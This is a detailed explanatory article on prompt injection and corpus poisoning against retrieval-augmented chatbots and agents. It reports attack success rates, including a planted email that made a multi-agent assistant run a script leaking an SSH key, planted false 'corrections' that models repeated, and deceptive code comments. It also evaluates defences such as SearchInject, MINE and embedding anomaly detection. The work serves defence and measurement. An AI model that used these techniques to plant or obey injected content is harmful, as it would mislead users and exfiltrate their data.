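| NFCorpus (medicine) | 36,000 | 100% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 87,000 | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
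| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | 74.0% |

The paper's summary reports a retrieval rate of nearly 100% across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, but this combines two experiments. One tested all 11 benchmarks with a single embedding model. The other tested all eight models on one benchmark of finance questions, where the planted text reached the top five results every time with seven models and 90% of the time with OpenAI's.

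The score that the planted text had to beat, s₅, helped predict the result, but the size of the collection didn't. In NFCorpus, where the attack always worked, s₅ averaged about 0.64. In MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed. A collection with many good passages on a subject is harder to attack than one with few. The kitchen shop probably has only a page or two about returns, so a planted text on that subject would have little competition.

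The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. Chang and colleagues prepared texts with each of the eight models and tested them on the other seven. Across the 56 pairs of different models, the texts reached the top five results 61% of the time on average, but rates for individual pairs ranged from 0 to 100%. Texts prepared with other models did worst against OpenAI's, at 0 to 30%.

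AI agents often rewrite the user's question before searching. This made a simpler method from earlier research, copying the user's question into the planted text, less reliable. In one email task with GPT-4o, the copied question got the text into the top five results 56% of the time, while the specially prepared words did so every time.

### From retrieval to action

The researchers gave the retrieved passages to a range of small and medium-sized open-weight models. For each question, one planted text told the model to answer "Yes". Success rates ranged from about 10% to 100% depending on the model and the collection, and averaged about 65%. The planted text always reached the top five passages in both HotpotQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and DBPedia, which covers people, places and other entities. However, the models obeyed it about 53% of the time in HotpotQA and 93% in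 DBPedia.

The differences were larger when GPT-4o acted as an email assistant. The researchers used real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and ten questions that one employee might have asked. They planted one email for each question and ran everything five times. The middle column shows the success rate when they gave the request directly to the model. The last column shows the rate when the assistant had to find a planted email containing both the prepared words and a copy of the question.

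| Attacker's aim | Request handed over | Email found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant answer "Yes" | 4% | 16% |
| Copy the planted text into outgoing email | 1% | 18% |
| Add a phishing link to outgoing email | 77% | 84% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 98% |
| Run a script, with one agent | 2% | 2% |
| Run a script, with several agents | 58% | 80% |

The planted email reached the top five in 98 to 100% of searches for every aim, so retrieval can't explain why the success rates in the last column range from 2 to 98%.

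In the last row, the study's best-known result, the user asked for a summary of emails on some subject, and a planted email made the system run a script that leaked a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. The results table gives a success rate of 80%, or about 40 of 50 runs, while the abstract gives it as over 80%. In this system, one agent read the email and another ran the code. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the script. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent accepted the script from another agent because it had no information about where the script originally came from.

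Handing over the request would have understated the danger here, giving 58% instead of 80%. But with GPT-4o-mini in the same role, it would have overstated the danger, giving 54% instead of 36%. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten questions and the results varied a lot between repeats.

All these requests blatantly told the model to ignore the surrounding content and claimed to be the only trusted source. In one published log, GPT-4o didn't comply and told the user that it had found an email with instructions to answer "Yes". A filter for override phrases might have stopped many of the emails, but the researchers didn't test any injection filters.

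### Defences aimed at the retrieval part

Instead, they tested three defences against the words that secure retrieval.

One defense was to rephrase the user's question before searching, so that it no longer matched the question the attacker had prepared for. In eight of the 11 collections, the planted text still reached the top five more than 90% of the time. In TREC-COVID, the rate fell to about 44%, roughly half its earlier level. In MS MARCO, it fell only from 69.8% to 67.9%, and it rose to 79.1% when the attacker prepared for several phrasings.

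The researchers also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. In the finance collection, 100 legitimate documents averaged 46.6 and 100 planted ones averaged 154.1. This was the only one of the three defences that noticed the retrieval part without knowing beforehand which words to look for.

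The filter stopped working once the attacker made the planted text more predictable, a simple change that lowered its average score to 14.4, well below that of the legitimate documents. A filter that also flagged unusually predictable text might catch this version, but the researchers didn't try one. They also reported no miss rate or false-alarm rate at any threshold, so we can't tell from the gap between the averages how well the filter would have worked even against the original texts.

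The remaining defence hid some of the words in each document. Hiding ten random tokens left retrieval of the planted text at 100%. Hiding exactly the attacker's words lowered it noticeably, but an operator wouldn't know which words to hide. Many of them were ordinary, and the most common one in the finance collection was "business".

None of the tests included hybrid search, which combines vector search with a keyword score such as BM25. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that a simple hybrid blocked every attack in its experiments, but those attacks used pairs of documents and were prepared differently.

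Keyword search is vulnerable because an attacker can use the question's words. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), text matched to the question caused most of the disruption to BM25 rankings. With a small embedding model, such text appeared in the results every time in both collections tested, and adding a payload didn't reduce the rate. The paper describes these as "retrieval-stage findings" that don't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

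### A measure for the whole pipeline

The EchoLeak calculation had five factors, including the email's arrival and the data's exit. An attack on the kitchen shop's answers needs only three, because the attacker can already add text to the store and the changed answer is the whole aim:

P(success) = P(passes the filter) × P(retrieved, given that it passes) × P(model acts, given both)

Suppose a planted text has a 90% chance of passing the filter, a 5% chance of then being retrieved, and a 40% chance of making the model act once retrieved. The attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.018, or 1.8%, of cases. If the attacker makes retrieval certain, the success rate rises to 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36%.

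Testing the filter alone would give a miss rate of 90%, and handing the text directly to the model would give a success rate of 40%. Both figures are correct, but they stay the same when retrieval goes from 5% to certain and the risk rises twentyfold. Measuring retrieval alone would give a reassuring 5%, although this may be the factor that an attacker can improve with the least effort. Halving the share of texts that pass the filter would prevent 0.9 successful attacks per 100 in the original case and 18 per 100 with certain retrieval.

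As with EchoLeak, the factors depend on each other. In the main phase of Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, submissions that the defences missed were much less likely to make the assistant call the email tool than those they detected. About 180,000 submissions were missed, of which 7,200 (4%) triggered the call, compared with 34,000 (19%) of the roughly 183,000 detected.

Measured separately, 50% of submissions got past the defences and 11% triggered the tool. Multiplying these rates gives 5.6%, but only 2.0% of submissions did both, so the product overstates the risk almost threefold. An accurate estimate requires measuring compliance on the texts that passed the filter.

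### Wording that suits the retriever, the filter and the model

The three factors can favor different wording. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can It Reach the Generator?* with a simulated shopping assistant. The attacker edits a product's description to get the product into the assistant's three recommendations. A retriever selects ten products, a reranker (a language model that sorts search results more carefully) passes on the best five, and a generator writes the answer. The table covers products that ranked tenth before the edit and averages the results for a keyword retriever and a vector retriever.

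| Text added to the product | Success if retrieval is guaranteed | Still in the top ten after the edit | Success in the full pipeline | Caught by Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override command | 44% | 59% | 15% | 92% |
| Persuasive text, as a review | 55% | 92% | 47% | under 1% |
| Persuasive text, as reasoning | 50% | 95% | 54% | 0% |
| Prompt refined by another model | 57% | 88% | 40% | 0% |

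The override command did worst at the retriever and the filter. It was unrelated to the product, so it diluted the description and pushed many products out of the top ten. The reranker then let through only about a third of those that remained. But when the command reached the generator, the product was recommended about 72% of the time.

The persuasive texts kept the description relevant to the customer's search. The version written as reasoning did slightly better in the full pipeline than with guaranteed retrieval, because it repeated the search terms and the retriever ranked it higher. Prompt Guard, the Meta detector that looks for explicit overrides, caught almost none of these texts. (The detection rates follow from the F1 scores that Yin and colleagues report, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Prompt Guard raised no false alarms in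 this test.)

Three other methods, which added token strings optimised with access to the model's internals, succeeded at most 2% of the time. These strings suited neither the retriever nor the reranker.

The persuasive texts met all three requirements, so the tension doesn't guarantee protection. However, the same 8-billion-parameter model was both reranker and generator, and the researchers chose it partly because it was highly vulnerable. They trained a version of Prompt Guard on examples from 104 searches, and it caught nearly all the attacks in other searches. But the training and test attacks used the same seven methods, so the result doesn't show that it would recognise new wording. When about one document in ten was an attack, 29% of its alarms were false.

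Yin and colleagues' override command stayed in the top ten 59% of the time, whereas Chang and colleagues' bare command never reached the top five. This is probably mainly because Yin and colleagues added theirs to a product description that already ranked tenth. The shop's planted request has the same advantage, since one plain sentence about "teal" would hardly change the vector of a passage about returns. It also contains no override phrase that would reveal it. It is more likely to fail because the model doesn't follow it, since in Rashidi's experiment the plain sentence worked only a third as often as the most overt framing.

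### What an end-to-end test has to state

A success rate for a whole pipeline is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports these conditions.

- The size of the document store, and how much of it is relevant to the questions. Size alone didn't predict Chang and colleagues' results across different collections, but adding legitimate documents to a given store can only raise the score that a planted text has to beat, or leave it the same.
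- The number of planted texts. Chang and colleagues planted one for each question. An attacker who plants five could fill all five places in the prompt and leave the model no legitimate passage to compare them with.
- The number of passages retrieved. A planted text that ranks fourth reaches a model that receives five passages, but not one that receives three.
- Where the questions came from, and whether the attacker knew them. Chang and colleagues used natural questions, but prepared each text for a question they already had. This is realistic for "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and less so for an unusual question.
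- A clean baseline, meaning the results for the same questions without the planted text. "Yes" is sometimes the right answer, so Chang and colleagues counted a success only when the clean collection had produced a different one.
- The number of attempts allowed, and what the attacker learns from each. As in Rahman and Kim's effort curve, the chances add up: if every attempt has an independent 1.8% chance, 50 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

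The email contest shows how much the last condition matters. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main phase met every requirement, but in the scenario where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini protected by a text classifier eventually succeeded. The success rate was 32% against a judge and 17% against all the defences together. Across all scenarios, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before beating the text classifier and 506 times before beating the judge.

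## SearchInject and MINE: filtering passages before the model reads them

A planted text reaches the model only if the retriever rates it as relevant to the user's question, so a defence can examine relevance as well as wording. Two proposals from November 2026 do this just before the passages enter the prompt. SearchInject, from researchers at Google and Harvard, withholds whole pages that look risky for a given question. MINE, from Qualcomm, keeps only the sentences that best match the question. SearchInject kept most planted pages away from the model, and MINE stopped nearly all the standard attacks in its tests. But neither team tested a planted request that is about the user's question, like the kitchen shop's planted sentence about returns.

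### How SearchInject scores a page

The filter that Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe in *SearchInject* gives each retrieved page a risk score based on three measurements:

- **Relevance (r):** the retriever's own score for how well the page matches the question.
- **Search abuse (a):** signs of the tricks that web spammers use to climb the rankings, such as repeating search terms or copying text from another page.
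- **Instruction likelihood (i):** a score computed from the page's words, word pairs and short strings of characters.

Two more terms multiply relevance by each of the other measurements, so that a sign of abuse can count differently on a highly relevant page than on a marginal one. The full score is

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir),

where b and the βs are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers don't publish these numbers, so it isn't clear whether high relevance makes a page more or less suspect. They also didn't test a version without the two products, so nobody knows whether those terms help.

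They set the threshold on a separate group of questions, choosing the value that caught the most planted pages while quarantining at most 0.5% of the clean candidates. That value, 0.974, caught 80% of the planted pages in that group. The filter goes through the retriever's top 100 pages in order, skips any that score above the threshold, and stops once it has kept ten. Lower-ranked pages replace the skipped ones, so a planted page that ranked twelfth can move up into the prompt.

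### Exposure for four types of page

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts with 300 new questions. They made four types of planted page for each question. The retrievers were BM25, a keyword method; latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older form of vector search; and a hybrid of both. The table shows exposure without and with the filter. Exposure is the share of cases in which the planted page was among the ten passed to the model.

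| Type of planted page | BM25 | Hybrid | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing (repeats search terms in the title and opening) | 100% → 8% | 100% → 8% | 98% → 8% |
| Doorway (opens with a summary written for the question) | 100% → 23% | 99% → 23% | 85% → 21% |
| Near duplicate (copies most of a relevant abstract) | 76% → 20% | 68% → 16% | 59% → 13% |
| Hidden metadata (puts search terms in indexed fields) | 100% → 12% | 100% → 12% | 96% → 13% |
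| All four | 94% → 16% | 92% → 15% | 85% → 14% |

The results don't separate marked from unmarked instructions, but most of the payloads were probably unmarked, because they came from BIPIA, whose injected sentences *SoK* classifies as plain commands. Most of the pages were still conspicuous because they used search tricks. The near duplicate, a relevant document with an instruction added at the end, is the closest to the shop's planted request.

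The abuse signal seems to account for much of the drop in exposure. Used alone, it reduced average exposure to 14%, about the same as the full score, while the instruction signal alone left it at 42%. But the abuse signal alone also removed many useful pages. It lowered NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, by 0.111, compared with 0.001 for the full score. Each version had its own threshold, so this isn't an even comparison. An attacker who can edit a document that already matches the question doesn't need search tricks, so the filter would depend more heavily on the instruction signal, and therefore on wording.

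That signal has a clear weakness. With the hybrid retriever, 50% of the pages with a question about the sentiment of some text reached the model, as did 48% of those with conversational requests. For three other kinds of unrelated task, 27 to 35% of the pages got through. If all 13 kinds of payload were equally common, these five would account for about 96% of the planted pages that reached the model. Liu's detectors also had trouble with this sort of request.

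The training data also included all four types of page, and the researchers fixed the test pages in advance, so the results don't show how the filter would handle a new type of page or an attacker who adapts to the filter.

### Reduced exposure and reduced attack success

Exposure covers only the retrieval part of the three-factor measure. To find out what the models did with the pages, Zhou and colleagues ran a follow-up with 104 planted pages, all of which reached the top five without the filter. The filter removed 83. The researchers gave the retrieved passages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, testing each model with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about untrusted material.

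The follow-up confirmed no hijacks, even without the filter, so it can't show whether the filter reduces attack success. Four cases in each set-up remained unresolved because the payload's instruction to use a substitution cipher didn't fully specify the cipher.

The models may simply have been poor at following these instructions. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced BIPIA, tested 25 models of that time. The attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average, but only 6.2% when the model was answering questions about news articles. On text tasks, more capable models followed the injected instructions more often. But small size can't be the whole explanation, because BIPIA attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on similarly small models in the June experiment with trained detectors.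 The task may also have mattered, since Zhou and colleagues asked for a verdict on a scientific claim, with an explanation, in at most 128 tokens.

The scoring also makes the zero less certain. Two planned human reviewers were unavailable, and the researchers finalized their automatic checks only after seeing preliminary labels.

Even if some attacks had worked, an 80% fall in exposure would not necessarily mean an 80% fall in successful attacks. As with the trained detectors, that depends on whether the filter catches the attacks that would have worked. The result may be better than the exposure figures suggest, because the five kinds of payload that most often passed the filter are the ones Yi and colleagues call task-irrelevant, and the models they tested obeyed these less often than other text attacks. Those models date from 2023, however, and current ones may differ.

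### The cost of withholding clean pages

Even at the 0.5% limit, the filter would withhold 5,000 of every million clean pages. On the new questions it exceeded that limit, withholding 0.59 to 0.65% of clean candidates, or 5,900 to 6,500 per million.

By comparison, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight of every million web pages. In a collection with that density, a filter that caught 80% of the planted pages would withhold about 780 clean pages for each planted one, even at the 0.5% false-positive rate. The true ratio could be lower, because their search found only injections with known wording and attackers may target the pages that people's questions retrieve.

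The rate counts each appearance of a page in search results, so a page that comes up for 20 questions counts 20 times, and the filter may withhold it for only some of those questions. At a rate of 0.6%, about one question in 17 would lose at least one clean page from its top ten results (1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 6%).

Withholding a legitimate page usually does little harm, because another page takes its place. On the collection without planted pages, the filter lowered BM25's NDCG only from 0.660 to 0.658. But a small collection may have no good replacement. If the filter withheld the kitchen shop's only page about returns, the chatbot would get passages about something else.

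The average also doesn't show whether losses are concentrated in a few sources. Zhou and colleagues warn that the filter might repeatedly block the same publisher. It could, for example, keep blocking a security manual because it is full of quoted commands. Scientific abstracts are a poor test of this risk because they seldom tell the reader to do anything.

### How MINE chooses sentences

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) assumes that useful sentences are close in meaning both to the question and to each other, and that an injected request is close to neither the question nor those sentences. The method doesn't try to recognise attacks.

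MINE splits the retrieved text into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long, and turns the question and every span into vectors. It then looks for the group of spans C with the highest value of

MI(q, C) − α × Var(C).

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Phan and colleagues use an approximation that depends only on the cosine between the question's vector q and the group's average vector c:

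MI(q, C) = −½ ln(1 − cos(q, c)²).

Var is the spread of the group, the average squared distance between each span's vector and c. The number α, set to 0.4, determines how much the spread counts.

For example, suppose five spans about returns have an average vector with a cosine of 0.80 to the question and a spread of 0.30. Their value is 0.51 − 0.12 = 0.39. Adding an unrelated request might lower the cosine to 0.78 and raise the spread to 0.54, which reduces the value to 0.47 − 0.22 = 0.25. Most of the loss comes from the larger spread, because one unrelated span among six hardly changes the average.

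Checking every possible group would take too long because 30 spans form more than a billion groups. MINE starts with equal weights on all spans and adjusts them in 20 small steps that increase the value. It then keeps the spans with the largest weights, five for short texts and 40 for long ones. It puts the highest-weighted first and tells the model to answer only from this evidence.

### MINE's results

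Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions about short encyclopedic texts. They presented the injected requests in several ways, including plainly and with a phrase telling the model to ignore previous instructions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Plain, no filter | Override phrase, no filter | Plain, MINE | Override phrase, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 91% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
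| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 77% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 76% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

The columns without a filter indicate how much a marker helps an attacker. A keyword filter that caught every override phrase, forcing attackers to use the plain request, would have halved the success rate on Llama 70B but cut it by only about an eighth on Llama 3B. With MINE, the wording made almost no difference.

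The next table compares MINE with other defences on Llama 70B, averaged over all five ways of presenting the request.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 39.4% |
| Repeating the user's question after the text | 29.4% | 68.2% |
| Filter that clusters similar passages | 52.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained detector that removes suspected injections | 0% | 69.0% |
| Keeping the five spans most similar to the question | 7.6% | 84.3% |
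| MINE | 0.6% | 91.9% |

The trained detector stopped every attack, but the model answered only 4% of the questions correctly when the request arrived through a gradual change of subject. Simple similarity ranking did quite well, so relevance accounts for much of MINE's benefit. Choosing the spans as a group still clearly helped. On Llama 3B, setting α to zero, which removes the penalty for spread, raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 12%.

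On clean texts, Llama 70B answered 92.5% of the questions correctly without MINE and 92.2% with it. But these questions suit MINE because a single sentence usually contains the answer. A user who asks for a summary or a comparison may need many sentences that don't resemble the question or each other. MINE could remove some of those sentences, and the tests don't measure that loss.

### Requests that are on topic

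MINE should remove an off-topic request however the attacker words it, but a request that resembles the question might survive. Phan and colleagues tested part of this with an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings, surrounded the request with text on the document's subject, and planted it in two places. Against Llama 70B, the attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases with short texts and 23.2% with texts of about 4,000 words, up from around 0.5% for the standard attacks. MINE still helped a great deal, since the same attack succeeded at least 90% of the time without a defence. However, the share of correct answers on the long texts fell to 65%.

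In this test, as in SearchInject's near duplicates, an unrelated request was placed in a relevant document. The kitchen shop's sentence is different because it specifies how answers about returns should end. Its vector would probably be close to both the customer's question and the rest of the policy, the two properties MINE selects for. If the sentence were shorter than 50 characters, MINE would also join it to a neighbouring one and keep or drop the two together.

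In a related method, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) use a model trained to detect contradiction to find and remove sentences that conflict with the user's task. They point out that an instruction about the output language doesn't conflict with a translation task, so they also remove any sentence that reads like a command. This extra check can catch some on-topic requests, but it makes the defence depend on phrasing again and may also remove legitimate instructions. The method removes at least one sentence from nearly every document, including harmless ones.

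Filtering by relevance is a weak defence when the attacker writes the whole document for the question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested a relevance filter against planted documents that made GPT-5.2 refuse harmless questions. The filter lowered the attack's success rate from 76% to 71% on one collection, from 69% to 67% on another, and from 95% to 79% on a third.

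In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon argue that a source can be relevant to a decision without having the authority to make it. They built 90 simulated tasks in which the agent must read material from an outsider, such as a buyer's evidence in a refund dispute. A defence that removes text conflicting with the user's request reduced the success rate of direct requests from 15.0% to 2.4%, but that of false claims about current facts, such as the authorised refund, only from 18.6% to 12.1%. The buyer's evidence is relevant to the dispute, but the user had specified that the platform's own record determines the amount. MINE's formula has no term for who wrote a sentence, so it can't distinguish relevance from authority.

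## Planted documents that contain no instruction

A planted document can change a chatbot's answer without containing an instruction. In March 2026, Amine Raji added three false financial documents to a store of five genuine ones, and a small language model then repeated the false figure 95% of the time. Cleaning the text as it entered the store made no difference. The filters described so far look for instructions or for passages unrelated to the question. Raji's documents were on topic and contained only claims for the model to repeat, like the kitchen shop's 10-day returns policy.

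### A false correction

Raji, writing as aminerj, published the results in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*. The test ran on one computer and used ChromaDB, a program that stores and searches vectors, and Qwen2.5 7B, a model from 2024. The genuine document was a plain financial summary that gave a figure of $24.7 million. The planted documents gave $8.3 million and presented it as a correction approved by the chief financial officer and the board. The prompt also contained the genuine summary, but the model answered with the $8.3 million figure.

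A false correction is stronger than a bare false statement because it also explains away the evidence against it. Lawrence Technological University's *RAG Security* describes a research attack, VENOM, that uses the same idea. A model that learned the right answer in training may still give that answer when a passage contradicts it, so VENOM's passages discredit the right answer as well as stating a false one. Raji's model had only the genuine summary to contradict the planted text, because its training data was unlikely to include a company's internal figures.

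The correction cancels an earlier fact much as an override phrase cancels an earlier instruction. But companies also issue real corrections, which would use similar words.

Raji tried five defences separately and then together. The table shows the published success rates.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Cleaning text on entry | 95% |
| Prompt hardening (warnings in the model's instructions) | 85% |
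| Anomaly detection on embeddings | 20% |
| All five layers | 10% |

The other two layers were access controls and output monitoring. According to a summary on daily.dev, anomaly detection did far better than either.

The cleaning step failed because it removes only text that fits a pattern, such as an override phrase, a forged role label or an invisible character. Raji's documents were readable business prose with nothing hidden in them, so no such pattern would have matched them.

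Some tools deliberately don't flag documents for being false. LatticeFlow AI offers a test that scores every document in a knowledge base as clean or adversarial. It flags documents that function as instructions and passes those that function as information. This avoids flagging how-to guides, but a knowledge base full of false documents could get a perfect score.

The 95% success rate comes from testing one disputed figure, and Raji ran the model at a setting that makes its output nearly the same each time. The rate therefore shows mainly that this one deception worked reliably, not that 95% of questions are open to it. The planted documents also seemed authoritative and outnumbered the others, and the 95% doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

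In a companion article, Raji disguised a payload as an internal compliance policy. The payload is an unmarked instruction, which Raji's *RAG Poisoning* lists as a separate threat from replacing true facts with false ones.

### Whether a store of five documents proves anything

Some readers on Hacker News objected to Raji's post. One wrote that adding three plain-language documents to a collection of five was not an attack, and that the system had worked as intended. Raji had already described the small collection as the best case for an attacker, and said that a mature one would require proportionally more false documents.

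Earlier research suggests that an attacker would need far fewer planted documents than that. Later work of this kind has followed PoisonedRAG, an attack that researchers first posted in 2024. Each planted text has to rank highly for a chosen question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. Lawrence Technological University gives the attack's success rate as over 90% with five coordinated documents. In a test collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts, five planted ones produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. If the number had to grow in proportion to the store, as Raji supposed, the attacker would have needed more than 1.6 million.

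Other material on the same subject protects a store, as it did in Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests. A 2025 benchmark compared 13 poisoning attacks and seven defences. The attacks did well on the usual question sets, but their success fell sharply when the researchers added more passages supporting the correct answer to the stores. None of the seven defences gave robust protection. Salesforce found a similar drop when it tested agents that search the web. About 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer in controlled tests, compared with nearly 25% when the agents searched among more than 100,000 clean documents.

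The objection is therefore right about the rate but wrong about the danger, because a company's figure for one quarter may appear in only one internal document. For questions about such figures, Raji's five documents are a fair model of a much larger store.

### Who can write to the store

Several readers objected that the attack assumes write access. One argued that it shows nothing new if the attacker has already compromised the knowledge base. Raji replied that the attacker doesn't need direct access to the knowledge base. Many systems take in outside text automatically, and inside a company, anyone who can edit a wiki page may be able to add to the knowledge base.

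This answers the objection for stores with such inputs. Some real stores do have weak points. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) found four problems in an open-source RAG chatbot that could lead to poisoned output, among other consequences. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks, also covers harmful content that people add by accident. But if only the finance department can add finance documents, and the system answers financial questions only from those documents, the attacker needs an insider or a stolen account. Raji's success rate applies only once the false documents are in the store, and a company can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

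Another reader thought the attack would fail if the chatbot cited its sources. Raji pointed out that the citations would lead to the planted documents. Anyone who followed one would find a confident correction marked as approved by the board. The citation would help only if it also showed that the correction came from, say, a support ticket.

### Anomaly detection on embeddings

The most effective single layer of defense in Raji's test used the embeddings that the system already computes for retrieval, not the documents' wording. Raji describes the warning sign as several documents that arrive together, have very similar embeddings and refer to each other.

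A simple version of the check takes a batch of new documents and computes

tightness = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs in the batch,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of two new documents. As an invented example, three false corrections of the same figure might have cosines of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, an average of 0.93. A lunch menu, a leave form and a sales report might average 0.30. A threshold of 0.90 would hold back the corrections and admit the rest.

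A reader called nzach raised two doubts about this. Comparing every new passage with every stored one would get slower as the store grew, and overlap is normal in real collections. For example, a store of interviews with one person will contain many legitimate passages that make the same point.

The speed problem looks manageable, because the retriever already finds nearest neighbours for every question. The overlap problem is more serious, because three regional versions of a sales report could easily be as similar as the three false corrections, arrive on the same day and cite each other. A genuine correction will also resemble the document it corrects. The fall from 95% to 20% shows the benefit of the check, but a store of five documents reveals little about how often legitimate documents like these would cause false alarms.

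Raji didn't answer nzach directly, but did reply to someone else who had said that nobody can reliably tell adversarial documents from legitimate ones. Raji agreed that this was true of the documents' content, but not of signals such as simultaneous arrival. That supports using the check against a careless attacker. An attacker who spaced the documents out over several weeks would weaken the signal, and one who planted a single document would leave no cluster. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), one of *PoisonedRAG*'s successors, describes an attack that needs only one false document, even for questions that combine several facts, and reports that the attack evaded existing RAG defences better than earlier ones did.

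Checking individual documents could still catch those that attackers prepare for particular questions. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* tested 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, question and planted information in medical question answering. The planted documents tended to differ from their target questions in a consistent way, and the researchers built a detector that uses this difference. It may not notice a false document written by hand, such as a returns policy with one number changed.

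Two financial summaries that differ only in one figure will have nearly the same vector. This casts doubt on Raji's other suggestion, that a document contradicting a well-established body of text would stand out almost immediately. Comparing vectors may reveal a campaign, but it is a poor way to tell which figure is true.

### False claims on a seized disk

Police and other investigators have begun to use language models to search seized computers, where the suspect may have written much of the material. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) distinguish between claims a suspect can plant for the investigator's model to treat as true and instructions a suspect can plant for it to follow. They argue that current defences do little against planted claims.

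Their example is DataSentinel, a detector that gives a model a known instruction together with the suspicious text. If the text diverts the model from that instruction, the detector raises an alarm. A false date in a chat log doesn't divert the model. The model still carries out the known instruction correctly, so the detector raises no alarm and the false date goes into the investigation.

Breitinger and colleagues classify a text by its effect on the reader, so the same sentence can belong to both categories. A human examiner would treat a note that a file "has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. The researchers conclude that a defender can't tell from the content alone which category a text will fall into, or which countermeasure to use.

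One demonstration used a disk image containing two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that identified the animals as triceratops. An agent running Google's small open-weight model gemma-4-12b was asked whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. It answered that there were none, but disclosed the note and its contents. Besides the false claim, the note contained a directive to disregard the earlier label, so the demonstration did not test a false claim alone. It was also a single run.

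The agent's tools returned every file as text, so the model had never received the photographs. In a follow-up, the researchers left the note in place but gave the model a tool that delivered the images, so it could check the note against them. With this tool, gemma-4-12b identified the note as contradicting the photographs. The fix worked for one of the two models they tried it on.

Restrictions on the agent's actions would not have prevented the rhinoceros answer, which needed only permission to read. In two other demonstrations, planted instructions made the agent write a file and contact an outside server, but both depended on permissions that an examiner had granted.

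### False assurances in code review

Models don't always believe false claims that they can check. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) took 100 pieces of code, each with one known security flaw, and added comments designed to hide it. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what the code does. The main deceptive version claimed that a security team had already approved the code and that other systems provided protection, and it cited fictional tickets. The published example also included an instruction not to report the flaw, so these comments too mixed claims with instructions.

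Across eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the comments changed the detection rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Without comments, the five commercial models found 89 to 96% of the flaws and the three open-weight models found 53 to 72%. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 samples, with named reviewers or references to real security standards, and these were no more effective.

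Thornton compared each sample with and without the comments using McNemar's test, which considers only the samples where the verdict changed. Suppose that a model misses six flaws only when the comments are present and two only when they are absent. If the comments had no effect, each of the eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. A drop of four points in 100 samples could therefore easily be chance, but it could also be a small real effect. The experiment rules out only a large effect of these comments.

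Breitinger and colleagues cite this result as evidence that false claims don't always work. Thornton's explanation is that a comment has to override code the model can see. When a model writes new code, nothing yet contradicts the comment. Planted text succeeded 75 to 100% of the time in earlier studies of code generation and scientific peer review. The financial figure also fits this explanation, because Qwen had two conflicting statements and no accounts from which to work out the answer.

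Thornton wrote the comments once and didn't model an attacker who revises them after each failure. In *ALIBI* (2026), an attacking model adapted its false comments to the target and succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four detection systems, far more often than with unadapted comments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews this work alongside a study of misleading descriptions of code changes. In that study, repeated refinement hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers, while blunt templates sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion. Access to the code evidently protects a model much better against generic false claims than against claims refined until they work.

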